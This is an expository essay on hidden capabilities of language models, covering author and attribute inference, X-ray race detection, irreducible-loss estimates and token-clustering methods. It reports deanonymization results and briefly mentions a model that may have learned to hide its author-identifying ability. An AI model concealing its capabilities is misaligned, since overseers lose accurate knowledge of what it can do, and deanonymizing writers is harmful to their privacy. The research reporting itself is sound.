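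For the main test, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labeled eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. The labeling took about 112 hours. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. They estimate that the model needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that people did.

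These figures can't show that GPT-4 is better than people at the task, because people supplied the answers. If a comment contained a clue that only GPT-4 could use, there would be no label to check its answer against. The labelers could also search the web for difficult cases and see which Reddit forum each comment came from, while GPT-4 saw only the comments. The labelers needed the forum's name for 51 labels. GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the comments alone, which is the best sign in the study that it used clues people had missed.

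Researchers already knew that writing reveals such attributes of its author, and had held yearly competitions on inferring them since 2013. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers can detect signs of personality type, country and gender in Reddit comments. The surprise was that a model could infer all these attributes without being trained to.

Naming the exact writer is much harder. The journalist Kelsey Piper drew attention to this task, which she gives to new models by pasting in unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words about a Ukrainian television series, as she reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It also named her from a student's progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Its explanations were often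 nonsense. Piper thinks the model responds to small habits of style and then makes up a reason.

A reader of The Argument proposed a less impressive explanation, that the model guessed Piper first because it had learned from its training data that she likes to play this game. This can't easily account for the result in *Claude knows who you are* (2026), where a little-known writer reports that Claude reliably named them from two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject they had rarely written about. However, in a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the next version of the model often refused and never guessed correctly. Commenters disagreed about whether it had lost the capability or had learned not to show it.

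*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test. Hal Daumé III, who had been a program co-chair of the machine learning conference ICML 2020, had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews and the names of the 3,342 people who wrote them. Neither the reviews nor the names had ever been public. Models were given one review at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews. Even with a list of the reviewers, picking at random would succeed only about 0.03% of the time.

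A model's skill at identifying a writer depends on having read that writer before. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name who wrote recent short stories, it was right for 92% of the stories by writers it had rated as well known to it, and for none of the 91 stories by writers it didn't know. This fits a suggestion by one commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* that the ability comes from ordinary pretraining. Web pages often print a writer's name next to the text, so recognizing the writer helps a model predict the name. It also helps the model predict the writer's next words.

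It's less clear that people can't do this. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model web search and asked it to identify 338 Hacker News users from profiles without names or links. It identified 226, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers argue that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make the work cheaper, at one to four dollars per profile. But their model could look things up. A well-connected researcher might recognize some colleagues' reviews from memory, but probably no one could name the writers of more than 8,000 reviews that way.

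### Race in X-rays

A network found information in medical images that experts didn't know was there. Earlier studies had found that AI systems for reading chest X-rays worked less well for some racial groups than for others, so Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, asked whether a network could predict a patient's race from the image alone. They trained networks on X-rays and other scans labeled with the race patients had reported, then tested them on images from other hospitals as well.

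The networks could detect race from X-rays, scoring from 0.91 to 0.99 on a measure called AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient from a racial group above a random patient from outside it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain this with differences that doctors already knew about, but predictions from body mass index alone scored only 0.55, and predictions from the pattern of diseases scored 0.61. The networks could still detect race after filtering had removed so much detail that people couldn't tell the image was an X-ray.

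Gichoya and colleagues didn't test radiologists against the networks, but radiologists knew of no visible sign of race in these images, and the study couldn't identify one either. Unlike the language models, these networks trained on labels for the task the researchers wanted to test, so somebody had to think of the task first. Other researchers had already trained networks to find diseases in some of the same collections of X-rays. Those networks may also have learned to detect race, but their diagnoses wouldn't have revealed it.

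## What does the remaining prediction error say about what is missing?

Every missing task raises a model's loss a little, so in principle we could measure how much a model is missing without identifying the tasks. We would subtract the lowest loss any predictor could reach from the model's loss. The difference would include tasks that people can't do or have never noticed. But nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and we couldn't work out from the difference alone which tasks are missing.

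### Two parts, one number

Suppose a sentence begins "At breakfast she always drank". Let $p(y)$ be the true probability that token $y$ comes next, meaning how often it would come next if the same kinds of writers produced this opening again and again. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives it. The model's average surprise at this point is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

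The two sides are equal because $-\log q$ equals $-\log p + \log(p/q)$. The entropy is the surprise that remains for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The divergence is the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities instead, and it is zero only if they match the true ones. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy is the irreducible loss and the divergence is the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls the irreducible part the Bayes-optimal loss and notes that it doesn't depend on the model.

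If the true probabilities are 1/2 for "coffee", 1/4 for "tea" and 1/4 for "milk", and a model swaps the first two, the entropy is 1.5 bits and the model's average surprise is 1.75 bits. The model could still reduce its average surprise by 0.25 bits. If writers instead choose among four drinks with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a model has learned these exactly, its average surprise is also 1.75 bits, but it has nothing left to learn because the entropy is 1.75 bits too.

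We could tell the two cases apart if we could see many continuations of the same context and count how often each one occurs. But most contexts longer than a few words occur only once, so we see only one continuation.

The model's confidence doesn't separate the two parts either. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a model could ignore the context, always give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, and still be perfectly calibrated. They also tried correcting only the probabilities of 45 public models, and one simple correction lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. A more flexible correction might gain more, but most of the reducible loss probably comes from the models not using information in the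 context, as we would expect if there are tasks they haven't learned.

### Estimating the irreducible loss

Researchers estimate the irreducible loss by training models of several sizes and extending the curve of loss against size. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25. The second improvement is half the first, and if the improvements keep halving, the loss will approach 2.0. If the third model's loss were 2.27 instead, and the improvements kept shrinking by the new ratio, the loss would approach 2.07. A change of 0.02 in one measurement therefore moves the estimate by 0.07.

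The best-known version of this method comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave $E$, the estimated irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues put $E$ at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula to data they recovered from one of the original paper's graphs and got about 1.82.

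Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a newer estimate by fitting curves to five families of models, which they tested on web text collected in August 2026. Their best value for the irreducible loss, $E$, was 0.317 nats per byte (a byte is about one character of English). Values from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well. They lowered the top of this range to 0.334 because $E$ can't be higher than a loss that a model has already achieved.

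Our estimate of how much a model is missing depends heavily on where in this range the true value lies. The largest models in one of the families, with 9.7 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.446. Their reducible loss is 0.112 if the top of the range is right and 0.186, about two thirds more, if the bottom is right.

The fitted constant is an extrapolation because every measured loss lies above it, and the curve may change shape beyond the largest model. The right formula is also uncertain, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried two that treat the reducible loss differently and neither consistently fitted better at the sizes they tested.

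The irreducible loss also depends on how much of the preceding text a predictor can see. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that their uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. On web text, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, though it did seem to level off on poetry. They consider it possible that the entropy per character would fall to zero with unlimited context, which would mean there is no irreducible loss.

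When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, the loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while the loss with long contexts fell much more slowly. So part of what a model lacks is probably the ability to use clues from many pages earlier.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits curves to estimate the loss that a model would approach as the context grows. For four models on the same web text, the estimates range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character. The entropy of a text can't depend on which model is used to estimate it, so at least some of this variation must come from the models or the fit. Estimates that don't use large language models converge extremely slowly as the amount of text grows, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

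### One token in a million

Even if we knew the irreducible loss exactly, a single missing task would be very hard to detect from the mean loss. For example, learning a task that saves 2 nats on one token in a million lowers the mean loss by only 0.000002 nats.

To detect such a change, we have to measure the mean loss very precisely. The loss varies a lot from one token to the next, and 3 nats is a plausible standard deviation. If the tokens are independent, the mean over $n$ tokens has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{n}$. For the change to equal two standard errors, we need

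$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 3}{0.000002}\right)^2 = 9 \times 10^{12}$$

That is 9 trillion tokens, as much as the entire training data of some models. Tokens on the same page aren't independent, which usually makes the number higher.

If we know what the task is, we can collect only the tokens where it matters. The change on those tokens is 2 nats, so by the same formula $(2 \times 3/2)^2 = 9$ tokens would be enough to detect it. That is a trillion times fewer than we need when we don't know the task, which is why researchers can easily test for carrying in addition but can't find an unnamed skill of the same size by watching the loss.

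The irreducible loss is also very uncertain on this scale. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a range 0.074 nats per byte wide, or about 0.36 nats per token, since their text has roughly five bytes per token. That range is wide enough to include the combined effect of about 180,000 missing tasks of this size.

Comparing two models on the same text greatly reduces the number of tokens we need. An unpredictable surname adds about the same loss to both models, so most of that loss cancels when we subtract one model's loss from the other's at each token. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, we need 90 billion tokens rather than 9 trillion. If the models were identical except that one had learned the task, the difference would be zero almost everywhere, and about 4 million tokens, only about four of them involving the task, would be enough.

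But real models differ in many ways at once. Suppose one token in a thousand also differs by 2 nats for some other reason. In 4 million tokens, the four we want are mixed with about 4,000 others, with nothing to distinguish them. Even if we found the four, we would still have to work out what they have in common. One model might do better on a token because it knew a fact or because it followed an argument from the previous page, and the difference in loss would be the same either way.

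### The last sliver of loss

nost worried that the most important abilities might be "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss", just above the entropy of text. The difference in loss might be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to tell it from sampling noise. nost accepted that loss would keep falling as developers added data and computing power, and that a model that understood every pattern in its text would have a large share of human abilities. But this doesn't say how soon the abilities would come. They might need ten times more computing power, or so much more that nobody could ever supply it.

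The post also quotes the writer Gwern, who once had similar doubts but came to argue the opposite. Gwern had found the case for learning from text "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, because subtle skills such as logical reasoning might need more text than exists. Gwern's view changed with GPT-3, which by Gwern's estimate had cut GPT-2's loss by about half. GPT-3 had also gained a lot of knowledge about the world and was better at picking up a task from a prompt. Gwern asked what another 30% reduction in loss would bring.

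nost doubted that GPT-3 had become meaningfully smarter. When prompted with examples, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task. Perhaps the lower loss had mainly made existing abilities easier to bring out.

Gwern's evidence is still a good answer to the fear that almost all important abilities come at the very end, as the loss nears its minimum. GPT-3 was far more useful than GPT-2, and its loss was well above any estimate of the minimum. But the evidence covers only abilities that GPT-3 had gained. It doesn't rule out that some important abilities come at the end, because a task's importance has nothing to do with its effect on the loss. For example, finding the one wrong step in a long published proof may help to predict only a few tokens in a billion.

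### Using a stronger model as the truth

We can't see the true probabilities, but a much better model might come close to them. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to separate two kinds of uncertainty. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one country fits well, so a model that is unsure lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, so even a perfect model would be unsure.

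Researchers compared LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with larger models from the same family. They used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger models couldn't have memorized them. If the small model was unsure about a token and a larger one was nearly certain, they concluded that the small model lacked knowledge. When they highlighted such tokens in a few articles, many were dates, people's names and technical terms.

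Ahdritz and colleagues then tested whether they could identify these tokens from the small model's internal activations alone. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, to separate tokens where the larger model was nearly certain from tokens where it was about as unsure as the small one.

A probe could do well at this for uninteresting reasons. Tokens that are hard for one model to predict tend to be hard for the other, so the researchers compared only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They also used the same preceding tokens in both groups, because the token after a period, for example, is often hard for any model to predict.

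When the larger model had 65 billion parameters, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.93, where guessing would give 0.5. The best possible rule based only on the small model's entropy reached 0.54. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia, but it still scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. So the small model's activations carry information about which of its gaps more knowledge would fill.

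This test was easier than real use because it left out tokens for which the larger model's predictions were only slightly uncertain. When the researchers included these tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The test also had equal numbers of both kinds of token, unlike ordinary text.

Another method needs no larger model. It gives the model a prompt completed with one of the model's own guesses, followed by the same prompt without the guess. The idea is that a model that lacks knowledge will copy the guess, while a model that knows there are many good answers will ignore it. On LLaMA 7B, this method distinguished the two cases with AUCs of about 0.7, but on the Pythia models it barely beat chance.

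The larger model hasn't learned every task either, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to some wrong labels. If neither model has learned a task, both make uncertain predictions, and the method treats the token as unpredictable. The method can therefore mark only what the larger model has learned. It is least useful for the strongest models, because there is no better model to compare them with. People can't replace the larger model, since they predict text worse than even small models do.

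### Equally good models with different gaps

Combining models of equal strength can also reveal gaps in what each has learned. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied groups of models that had the same design and training data but started from different random numbers. One group had eight models with about 400 million parameters each and an average loss of 0.588 nats per byte. Combining the eight models' predictions lowered the loss to 0.562, which would not have happened if the models had all learned exactly the same things.

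If the irreducible loss is 0.317, combining the models removed about a tenth of their reducible loss. The rest includes errors common to all eight models. In larger models, disagreement seems to account for a larger share of the reducible loss, but how much larger depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss.

Disagreement can still show where to look for missing tasks. It was often higher on specialized text, such as chess games, folk tunes and formal mathematical proofs, than on ordinary web pages. For the larger public models, it also predicted where the loss was reducible better than a probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues used. However, the researchers needed a stronger model to judge which loss was reducible, so this comparison has the same limit. Disagreement also can't reveal a task that every model lacks in the same way, because their predictions agree.

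### Structure that looks like noise

Some text has structure that no practical model could use. Computers make random-looking numbers by running a short string of bits, called a seed, through a fixed procedure. Suppose a program turns a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. Because the seed determines all the million bits, their entropy is at most 128 bits. In theory, a predictor that knows the program could try every seed, find the one that matches the first few hundred bits and predict the rest perfectly. But there are $2^{128}$ possible seeds, far more than any computer could try.

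A program of this kind is a pseudorandom generator if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. No efficient algorithm can then predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, so a practical model's total surprise at the million bits will be about a million bits. By our definition, nearly all of this is reducible, although no practical model can reduce it. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

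Text that can only be predicted by reversing a hash is hard in a similar way. Such text makes the irreducible loss difficult to estimate. Larger models predict it no better than small ones, so a fitted curve counts all of the loss on it as irreducible.

Several researchers have redefined information to take account of what a predictor can do. In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed measuring entropy relative to a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all networks of a certain size:

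$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y \mid X)\right]$$

The V-information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is how much seeing $X$ lowers this value. An encrypted letter and its key together determine the original text, but they carry almost no V-information about it for predictors that can't run the decryption. Decrypting the letter makes the information usable to them, so processing a message can increase its V-information, whereas in Shannon's theory processing can never add information.

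Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that this definition limits the time a predictor takes to run but ignores the time needed to find it. Their own measure separates structure that a limited observer can learn from apparent noise. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

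where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and $P(X)$ is the probability it gives to the data. The program's length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure worth learning. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string like 010101 repeated many times has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient observers, the output of a pseudorandom generator looks almost exactly like coin flips by both measures.

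They also showed the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict what a given row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The models soon predicted almost perfectly with rule 15, but with rule 54, which produces complex patterns, their loss kept falling slowly as training went on.

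The models made no progress on rule 30, even though it is as short as the other rules. The starting row completely determines the result, so the irreducible loss is zero, but the loss curve looks the same as it would for coin flips.

A loss that doesn't fall with a given amount of computing power may still fall with more. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps and hid some of the starting cells. The models learned to infer what they could about the hidden cells, but this took exponentially more computation as more cells were hidden. With rule 54, a model that worked through the steps one at a time did worse than a model that predicted the result directly, until the step-by-step model had enough computing power and suddenly did better. So a flat curve shows only that a certain kind of model with a certain amount of training hasn't learned to predict the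 text, which may still be predictable.

A low final loss doesn't show how much a model has learned either. The area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss is a rough estimate of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues compared two formats for chess games, one with the moves followed by the final position and one with the final position first. With the position first, the model had to work out how the players could have reached it. This format had a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity, and the model trained on it later judged chess positions more accurately.

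Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in bits, so it doesn't identify which tasks a model has learned or lacks. Nor can anyone prove in general that a model has found every pattern in a text. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which shows that any fixed system of proof has a length, often no more than a few thousand bits, beyond which nobody can use it to prove that a particular string needs a program that long to produce it. We can prove that a text has a pattern by finding a shorter program that produces it, but if the text is long, we can't prove that no such program exists.

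## Can a model's predictions be sorted into the skills behind them?

A model's mean loss averages over every task, but researchers can also record its loss on each token. If a model uses the same skill to predict two tokens, the two predictions should have something in common inside the network. A program could then group the tokens without knowing what the skill is, and a person could read each group and try to name the skill. Researchers have found hundreds of groups in small models this way, many of them easy to name. Finding skills that a model lacks is much harder, because the groups form around what the model has learned.

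### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why the mean loss falls smoothly as models grow, although some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Their quantization model makes three assumptions:

1. Knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, and a model has either learned a given quantum or hasn't.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
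3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law, so a few quanta are very common and a great many are rare.

In the simplest version, each token depends on just one quantum. If we number the quanta from the most common to the least, the fraction of tokens that depend on the $k$-th is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall. Dividing by $\zeta(\alpha+1)$, the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, makes the fractions add up to 1.

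Suppose a token's loss is $b$ before the model learns the quantum it depends on and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a mean loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where the last step replaces the sum with an integral. The irreducible loss is $a$, and the rest falls as a power of $n$, even though the model learns each quantum all at once. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the model's size, so the reducible loss is also a power law in size.

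Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of public models of different sizes. With $\alpha = 0.083$, $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is about 12.6. After a model has learned a million quanta, the share of its original reducible loss that remains is

$$\frac{(10^6)^{-0.083}}{0.083 \times 12.6} \approx 0.30$$

The millionth quantum helps with about one token in 40 million. To halve the remaining 30%, the model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many quanta. If this is right, a model lacks a huge number of skills, each far too rare to show up in the mean loss.

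However, the 30% depends heavily on the exponent. The 0.083 comes from fitting a power law to the whole mean loss. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the irreducible loss its own term and got an exponent of 0.34 for model size. With that exponent, less than 1% of the reducible loss would remain after a million quanta. The theory predicts a long tail of rare skills either way, but we can't be confident how much of the loss lies in the tail.

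*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to derive a formula for how loss depends on both model size and the amount of unique text. Both limit how many quanta a model can learn, which would explain why making a model larger helps less when there is little unique text to train on.

### A test with 500 known skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem made of 500 puzzles. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position determines which puzzle the network must solve. Each puzzle has its own hidden set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones there is odd or even. If the three positions hold 1, 0 and 1, for example, the answer is "even". They made some puzzles much more common than others, following a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$.

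The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly. The network learned the common puzzles first, roughly in order of frequency. Averaged over all 500 puzzles, these sudden drops produced a loss that fell smoothly as a power law.

The details matched the theory less well. A puzzle half as common should have taken twice as long to learn, but it took only about 1.75 times as long. As a result, the loss fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 rather than 0.29.

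This problem also has discrete skills by design. If you know only two of a puzzle's three positions, you still can't predict the answer better than chance, so there is little room for gradual progress, though language might be different.

### One skill per token, or several

To see how language compares, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers.

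On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. They call these polygenic, because several quanta seem to affect the prediction. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", for example, a model predicts the next token better once it has learned that a place name follows, and better again once it has learned that the lake is in Sweden.

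They couldn't be sure which tokens were monogenic. They had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops may have been noise.

If most tokens are polygenic, we can't sort each token into a single correct group. But a method that assumes one skill per token might still work on the simplest cases, and Michaud and colleagues tried such a method next.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

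The method Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) starts by computing the gradient of the loss on each token separately. The gradient lists how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss on that token. If a model uses the same part of the network to predict two tokens, the two gradients should be large for the same parameters.

The method then scales every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters. For each pair of tokens, it takes the dot product $c$ of their scaled gradients and computes the angular similarity

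$$s = 1 - \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

The similarity between two tokens is 1 if their gradients point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. Finally, an algorithm called spectral clustering treats the tokens as a network, with stronger links between more similar tokens, and divides them into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

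Michaud and colleagues used QDG with their smallest model, which has 19 million parameters, to sort 10,000 tokens into 400 groups. Many groups made sense, though not all. One contained different numbers, each of which continued a numerical sequence. In most groups, the same token appeared throughout, and the model usually predicted it for a consistent reason. They also applied QDG to a model trained on simple children's stories. One group contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve choosing the right noun from earlier in the story.

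The group sizes gave a rough test of the theory. If the frequencies of quanta follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.083$, a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of about -1.08. The measured slope was -1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

This is weak evidence for the theory. QDG gave a slope of about -1.1 on the 500 puzzles, where the true slope was -1.4. The frequencies of ordinary words also follow a power law with a slope near -1. Since most groups contain predictions of a single token, their sizes might reflect how common those tokens are rather than how often the model uses each skill.

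QDG could not have revealed an unlearned task, because Michaud and colleagues used only tokens that the model already predicted with a loss under 0.1 nats, which means a probability above 90%. They reasoned that they couldn't group predictions by mechanism if the model had no working mechanism for them, and that low-loss tokens were more likely to be monogenic. But these tokens contribute very little to the mean loss. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. If the model lacks a skill, the tokens that require it are probably in this group, mixed with text that nobody could predict.

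Removing the filter probably wouldn't solve this. The gradient on a badly predicted token shows how to make that token more likely, but following it won't necessarily teach the model the missing rule. If the model failed to predict "Sweden", for example, the easiest improvement may be to make "Sweden" slightly more likely everywhere.

Michaud and colleagues described QDG as "neither very principled nor scalable" and expected others to develop better methods.

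### Sudden learning under a smooth curve

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) groups tokens by when and how the model learned them. Tokens that depend on the same skill should improve at the same time, which suggests grouping tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes. But a polygenic token, which depends on several skills, may improve at a different time for each skill, and its loss curve adds these improvements together. If there are enough of them, the curve looks smooth even if each one was sudden.

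Their method, called POLCA, tries to separate the improvements. We can think of all the parameters of a network as the coordinates of a point, which moves a little with each step of training. We can divide each movement into parts along a set of perpendicular directions $b$, just as we can divide a walk into a part going north and a part going east. For a token $x$, the change in loss between two saved versions of the model, with parameters $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, is then approximately

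$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

For each direction, the first factor is how steeply the token's loss rises or falls along it, and the second is how far the model moved along it. For example, if the loss falls by 2 nats per unit of distance in one direction and the model moved 0.1 units that way, that movement lowered the loss by 0.2 nats. If movement in another direction raised the loss by 0.15 nats, the total loss fell by only 0.05 nats, which would barely show on the ordinary loss curve.

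The full method adds a small correction for curvature. It chooses directions in which the loss over many examples curves most sharply at different points in training, and discards those along which the average loss went up. Adding up the changes in a token's loss along one direction gives a loss curve for that token and direction. POLCA then groups curves of similar shape, one direction at a time, so the same token can belong to several groups.

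Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked 5,000 digits in the answers and knew which ones required a carry. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but didn't isolate carrying. Even in the best group for carrying, only 51.4% of the digits required a carry, which is hardly better than the 47% or so of all tens and hundreds digits that require one when the numbers are random. With POLCA, 97.3% of the digits in the best group required a carry, and that group contained 73.6% of the carry digits that the method grouped.

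The researchers needed the carry labels to pick this group from all those that POLCA found along up to 50 directions. Someone who had never heard of carrying would have had to read the groups and work out what the members of this one had in common.

With random directions, the best group still reached 90.2%, so most of the gain came from splitting the loss rather than from the choice of directions. But random directions were worse at finding skills that the network learned late. The main change came after the mean loss had levelled off in only 3.1% of their groups, compared with 35.5% for POLCA's usual directions and none for ordinary loss curves.

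Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose, which left 26. Of these, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another consisted of phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The loss on similar phrases that didn't rename anything, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way along the same direction. The ordinary loss curves showed sudden changes only very early in training.

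Nobody knows the full set of skills in English, so this experiment couldn't measure how many POLCA missed. The descriptions came from the parts of speech of the token and the three tokens before it. A skill that depends on meaning, or on something a page earlier, would probably get no simple description. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded groups likely include other interpretable skills.

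POLCA doesn't require the model to predict a token well by the end of training, so unlike QDG it could detect a skill that helped only a little with a difficult token. But it discards tokens whose loss rose along a direction, and it would miss a skill that the model never began to learn, because no loss curve would fall.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs many saved versions of a model and repeated calculations of the loss's curvature across all its parameters. Random directions worked fairly well for carrying, so directions that take less computation to find might be enough for larger models. Saving versions often enough may be harder, and with fewer versions the curves would contain less information for grouping.

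### Grouping tokens by a model's response to its data

*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced another way to compare predictions, by measuring how parts of a model would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a particular token in a particular context. These responses are called susceptibilities. The parts are usually attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

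Nobody has to retrain the model to measure this. A program makes many small random changes to the trained parameters, favoring those that keep the overall loss low. The susceptibility of a head $C$ to a token $y$ in a context $x$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

where $w$ is the changed set of parameters, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, $L$ is the mean loss and $\phi_C$ measures the effect of changes to the head. As *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) explains, the value is negative if the changes to a head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the loss overall. That study used a model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads, so each token got a list of 16 numbers. Tokens with similar lists are probably ones that the model predicts in similar ways.

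*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) applied this to 780,000 tokens and a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The algorithm found 510 groups of tokens, each with many close neighbors inside it and few outside. A language model labeled each group, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of the 30 random groups they examined, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

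Many groups depended on a token's role rather than its identity. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics went into different groups, as did the opening parentheses in $f(x)$ and in a list of answers labeled (a), (b) and (c). Other groups combined different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. This is an improvement on QDG, where most groups contained only one token.

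Of the 510 groups, 259 matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a slightly larger Pythia model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set. Since the two methods work differently, the overlap makes it less likely that the groups are just a product of the clustering. The groups that didn't match may still be real, because the comparison used another model and the clustering put each token in only one group, even if several patterns helped to predict it.

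According to Gordon and colleagues' theory, the method separates tokens only by patterns the model has learned to respond to. If a model had never learned the difference between the two uses of a parenthesis, both would probably end up in the same group. A person could infer from the mixed group that the model lacks a skill, but only if they already knew the difference.

Comparing models might help identify skills that nobody recognizes, because a group that stays together in a small model but splits in a larger one could reflect a skill that only the larger one has learned. Current results are too noisy for this. When Gordon and colleagues searched larger Pythia models for groups, they found only 241 to 358, compared with the original 510, although larger models almost certainly have more skills. They suggest that measurements get noisier as models grow, and that responses to more patterns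 may make the groups harder to separate. The original groups remained fairly coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that the method works on the largest models.

### Skills that depend on other skills

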